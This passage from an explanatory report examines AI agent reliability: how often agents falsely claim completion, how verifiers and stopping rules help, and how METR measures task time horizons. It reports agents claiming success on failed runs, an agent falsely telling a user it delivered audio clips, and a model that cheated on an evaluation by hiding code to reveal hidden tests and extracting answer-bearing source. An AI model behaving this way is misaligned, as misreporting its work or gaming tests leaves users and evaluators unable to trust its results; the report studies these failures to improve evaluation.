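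Judges can do better when they examine the result instead of the agent's account. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that control robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that received only the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The agents had received the same images, so they often claimed success despite having evidence of failure. To use such a judge, a developer would also need to know how often it rejects completed work.

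### Checks that test the wrong thing

Agents often run a check before they stop. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 51 tasks. In each, the agent must install the software behind a published research paper on an empty machine so that one of the paper's experiments runs. A hidden verifier runs a short version of the experiment. Success rates ranged from 7.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 51.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex, with Grok 4.20 at 11.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 27.5% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 47.1%.

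Of the 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent chose to stop. In 60 of those, the agent wrote SUCCESS in its summary, and in another 32 it wrote PARTIAL. The three strongest models accounted for 32 of these 102 runs. They had run a meaningful check in every one, but the check tested the wrong thing or less than the verifier did.

In one case, GPT-5.3-Codex had to install AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. It reported success after the method's code library passed a test on a toy model. But the paper's experiment trains a real language model and needs other software that the agent had never installed, so the verifier's run crashed at once. The agent's test was a fair check of the library but didn't show whether the task was done. The instructions partly explain the mistake, since they called for "a simple test" and the agent couldn't see the verifier.

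*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Kimi K3 in a harness called openJiuwen. Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of command-line work. It wrote a final report in 35 of those runs, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In three of these runs, the agent had seen a discrepancy during its checks but attributed it to something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test program. The grader later failed those runs because of the same discrepancies.

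### Stopping too early or too late

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, list both errors among agent failures, calling them "premature termination" and "termination miss". An ordinary success rate doesn't distinguish these errors from a failure to do the work. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, therefore gave agents 1,000 tasks in simulated houses and used two scores. One records whether the house reached the required state, and the other also requires a correct final report. The agents saw only first-person images and were not told whether their actions had worked.

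Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the required state about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. When they also had to report that they were done, their scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. InternVL's score fell mainly because, in 201 of the 399 runs in which it reached the goal, it kept going until it ran out of steps, mostly walking around the house.

Other models reported success too soon. Claude Sonnet 4 made a false report in 69.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Across the ten models that the researchers studied in detail, 65% to 88% of false-success reports came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant. Such an agent may have misread the scene or reported success just to end the run, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

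Telling the agents when an object was out of reach or their path was blocked helped some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with the report included rose by 13.0 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but its score rose by only 0.9 points because it mostly failed in other ways instead.

Newer models look better in Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, where agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. Each model and harness made three attempts at 25 tasks. The agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden verifier checked the result:

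| Model and harness | Failed attempts (of 75) | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5, the benchmark's own harness | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 |

Astra overclaimed in 15% of its failed attempts, and Opus in 34% with the benchmark's harness and 27% with Claude Code. Opus's rate was lower with Claude Code because more of those attempts hit a limit before the agent could make a claim, not because its judgement was better. When Opus did make a claim after failing, it was false 48% of the time with either harness, compared with 18% for Astra. Across all attempts, 95% of Astra's claims of success were true, compared with 73% for Opus with either harness.

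Agents rarely reported failure after succeeding. Astra and Opus with Claude Code each did so once. False claims of success are the bigger concern for users on these tasks, whereas in the telecom conversations Astra was slow to report completion.

### What should decide that a task is finished?

**A separate verifier** is the most reliable option where the environment state is readable. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that the harness should let a check that the agent can't modify decide whether the work is done, and should measure how often that check accepts bad work. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking whether the requested state actually held reduced incorrect final claims by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 144 matched pairs of runs. The benefit varied by model because some already check well by themselves.

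Such checks can take a lot of work to build. For DeployBench, people had to get each paper's software working, choose an experiment and write a verifier for it. DeployBench gives this work as the reason it has only 51 tasks. The work is easier to justify for a job that a company repeats every day than for one it does once.

A verifier that checks only the final state also can't train an agent to be honest along the way. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver some audio clips through a route it wasn't permitted to use. The tool rejected the request. One agent apologised, and the other falsely told the user that it had delivered the clips. Both later delivered them properly and received the full reward, so the reward did not favour the truthful reply.

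If the harness decides when a task is done instead of relying on the agent's signal, it must also do something useful when the agent stops too soon. Wang, Wang and Wu compared stopping rules with eight models on 12 simple tasks. When a COMPLETED tag or a missing tag ended the run, agents finished 40.8% of the tasks. When a reply without a tool call handed control back to the user, they finished 53.8%. When the harness read the state itself and told the agent to continue, they finished 81.1%. But that message also let the agent fill in missing details with default values, as the user's messages did under the other two rules. Without this permission, completion fell to 40.8%. Under the first rule, false claims of completion ended only 1.6% of the runs, while missing tags ended 22.7%.

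**A customer who can check the result** may explain why only 3% of failed telecom runs were false successes. The telecom customer can object if the phone still doesn't work, but the shop's customer can't see the order database. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only area of its kind in the data and differs from the others in other ways too. Relying on the customer to check takes the customer's time and works only if they can see the problem. A customer waiting for a refund may not notice a failure for several days.

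**Completion checks written beforehand** give the agent a definite target. Before an agent moves the shop's orders to a new database, the owner could specify that the job is done only when the old and new record counts match, no program still reads the old database, and all the tests pass. Writing these checks takes much less work than building a full verifier, and the harness can run them. Wang, Qian and colleagues recommend that agents derive such a check from the paper and its code, but they didn't test whether this works. If the agent writes the check itself, it may choose one that is too weak, as in the AdaLoRA example, so somebody who knows the task should at least read it.

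Some work has no state to read, because no database records whether a market report is balanced or a new logo suits the shop. An agent that buys from somebody else's website can't inspect the seller's records, but it can open the list of orders, which is better evidence than its memory of clicking the button. In these cases a person has to review the work, or at least a sample of it. A classifier like Advani's can help choose the sample once someone has labelled enough earlier runs to train it.

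## How long a task can agents carry through, and what stops them?

In November 2026, the best public agents had an even chance of completing software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This figure, called a time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

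### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them on a set of tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. An agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

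P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

*tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported METR's August 2025 estimate that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 25 minutes. These estimates give a *b* of about 0.8. On this curve, GPT-5 would complete about 64% of tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and 36% of tasks twice as long as that horizon.

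METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 to 3.6 hours. The first three rows of this table use the larger set, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

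| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | – |

From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment and colleagues now estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. The rise from 1 hour to 27 hours in 21 months implies a slower doubling time of about 4.4 months, but those two figures come from different sets of tasks.

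### What the numbers leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can grade. METR times people who start without any background on the project, so it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for somebody who already knows the code. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their results are substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

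Of the 228 tasks, 31 take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cost is the main obstacle to timing people on long tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the November 2026 tasks also rely mostly on estimates.

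The intervals widen when a model succeeds at nearly every task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. With so few hard tasks left, METR could hardly tell at what task length the model's success rate would fall to half. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours from that task set were unreliable, so the 27-hour figure needed new, harder tasks.

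Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because making all the tasks longer or shorter by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. One untested possibility is that METR gave the harder tasks to its stronger professionals, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

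Cheating also complicates estimates of a model's time horizon. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

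### The arithmetic of errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

The number of steps the agent can complete half the time is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

which is 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task ten times as long. A benchmark of short questions would barely register this improvement, although it could decide whether the agent is any use for a day's work.

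Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. He replaced steps with time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in human minutes. This is called a constant hazard rate, and it makes success decay like a radioactive element:

P(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then complete 25% of 54-hour tasks. To find the length it can complete 80% of the time, set P to 0.8:

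*t* = *h* · log₂(1 / 0.8) ≈ 0.32 · *h*

If an agent completes 27-hour tasks half the time, and its risk of failure is the same for each hour of a task, it should complete tasks of about 8.7 hours 80% of the time. For 99% success, the same calculation gives only about 23 minutes, so a company that needs near-certainty could delegate only much shorter tasks than the 27-hour figure suggests.

Ord found that the model fitted the early data reasonably well. METR's 80% figures from 2025, however, are lower than it predicts:

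| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

If the ratios for these two models still hold, a 27-hour horizon at 50% success corresponds to roughly 5 or 6 hours at 80%, rather than the 8.7 hours Ord's curve predicts. The measured curve is flatter, so agents fail more often than Ord predicts on short tasks and less often on very long ones.

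### Why recovery changes the calculation

Both formulas treat every error as fatal, but a coding agent that breaks a test usually gets an error message and can try again. Suppose the agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and repairs nine out of ten mistakes. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Bi and colleagues note that capable agents often correct their early mistakes, so the first mistake in a failed run may be unrelated to the failure.

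An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices, and mistakes are easier to notice in some tasks than in others. A crash comes with an error message, but an agent that misreads what the customer wanted may not get one. A per-step success rate measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

Mixing easy and hard kinds of work also makes success fall more slowly with task length than the simple model predicts, even if the hazard rate is constant within each kind. Suppose an agent has a 10-hour horizon on the half of its tasks that give clear feedback and a 30-minute horizon on the other half. It succeeds on 93% and 25% of one-hour tasks in the two groups, or 59% on average. For two-hour tasks, the rates are 87% and 6%, or 47% on average. A single constant hazard rate that gave 59% at one hour would give only 35% at two.

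Real results show such a split. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on another third and failed every time on the rest. Its 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

### When errors cause more errors

The simple calculation also assumes that steps are independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. On every turn it gets some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the model is given both the procedure and the numbers, any failure must be a failure of execution.

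Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were already nearly perfect on a single turn. But accuracy per turn fell as the run went on. To check whether the growing context was the only cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got a later turn wrong. They call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size alone didn't eliminate it. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue a text as it began, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

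When the Qwen3 models could reason before answering, errors in the history no longer lowered their accuracy. With reasoning, GPT-5 also carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single reply and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432, while models that had to answer without reasoning managed only a few.

This is a narrow test, since adding up numbers is much simpler than repairing a program, but the pattern may also occur in real work. SWE-agent's edits in 2024 were much less likely to succeed after one had failed. Self-conditioning may explain only part of that drop, because difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

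### How long runs go wrong

One common failure is repeating an action that has already failed or achieved nothing, which Bi and colleagues call a step loop. In Shahnovsky and Dror's WebArena runs with GPT-4o-mini, about a fifth of the actions repeated the previous one, though some repeats, such as scrolling twice, are sensible. Models can also repeat themselves over longer stretches. In the program searches that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of the added lines restored code that the search had already deleted.

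An agent can also lose part of its goal when the harness compresses the history. In the program-building runs of Salle and colleagues, about two of the three rules against cheating were missing after ten summaries. Sometimes the instruction is still in the context but the model overlooks it, which Bi and colleagues list separately as a "context miss". Saving the instruction in a file helps when compression has removed it, but doesn't address a context miss, because the model already has the instruction.

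The most damaging errors may be false beliefs, because the steps an agent bases on them can look reasonable. In Huang and colleagues' navigation game, agents that had guessed the map carried on from the wrong room in 20% of planning rounds, usually until the game rejected a move. A coding agent that wrongly believes a library is installed may write several files before it discovers the mistake, which leaves it more work to undo.

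These percentages come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which failure is the most common. Bi and colleagues' own collection doesn't show this either, because they made it by inserting failures into successful runs. Tests on it do show that such failures are hard to diagnose. GPT-5.1 on its own identified the cause correctly only 18% of the time. Their system, which first converts the trajectory into a structured graph of steps, was correct 28% to 54% of the time, depending on the set-up.

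### What happens on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for real work instead of a benchmark. In October 2026, the company's internal agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

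Part of the improvement may come from the researchers. The mix of tasks changed over those months, and people may have learned which jobs are worth handing over. They delegated heavily, with agents running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, though this measures activity and not the quality of the work.

In these figures, success again falls more slowly with task length than the constant-hazard model predicts. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate should fall to 21%, but the agents completed 35% of the longer tasks. March's 23% should fall to 5%, but they completed 13%.

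Success also depends heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Between OpenAI's two length bands, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 37%. At that rate, the coding tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks for length alone to explain the gap. A difference in feedback seems more plausible, since a training run produces a steady stream of numbers to check, while serving code has to work with a large system that the agent sees only in part.

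On such work, agents are far less reliable than METR's figures might suggest. Extending the line between OpenAI's two bands gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure agrees with an estimate by Naam, reported by Faisal. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that METR's trend implies 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

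The gap is real, but the ratios are unreliable. Naam extrapolated the METR figures from a general index of model ability, so they aren't measurements of the same agents. The task lengths also aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers know their projects, while METR's professionals start without that familiarity. Some delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and a task on which the agent needed one small correction doesn't count as completed unaided. Even so, "27 hours" far overstates the length of ordinary office projects that agents can be relied on to complete.

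### Why length alone doesn't predict success

The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of its difficulty for an agent. A person may spend most of an hour reading documentation that the model learned in training. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with 26 AI systems, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends publishing plots of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, especially as new task sets include longer tasks.

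How far an agent gets also depends on how precisely the task can be specified. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that agents have written a working C compiler and ported a large game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs have exact definitions of success, and the agent can test its work against them repeatedly. Work that calls for judgement has no such test. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the results good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee.

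Some long tasks are many independent short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Debugging a complex system for several hours is a single long task, because each repair makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Cotra suggests that many of the largest projects are more like the mathematics problems than they look. A team can split a month's work into parts with clear boundaries, which is much harder to do with a single day's work. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project and others could do the parts, using written records to connect their work. They might then make progress on projects of almost any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from an overall understanding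 that a list of tickets can't capture. She estimates that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself be a two-month task.
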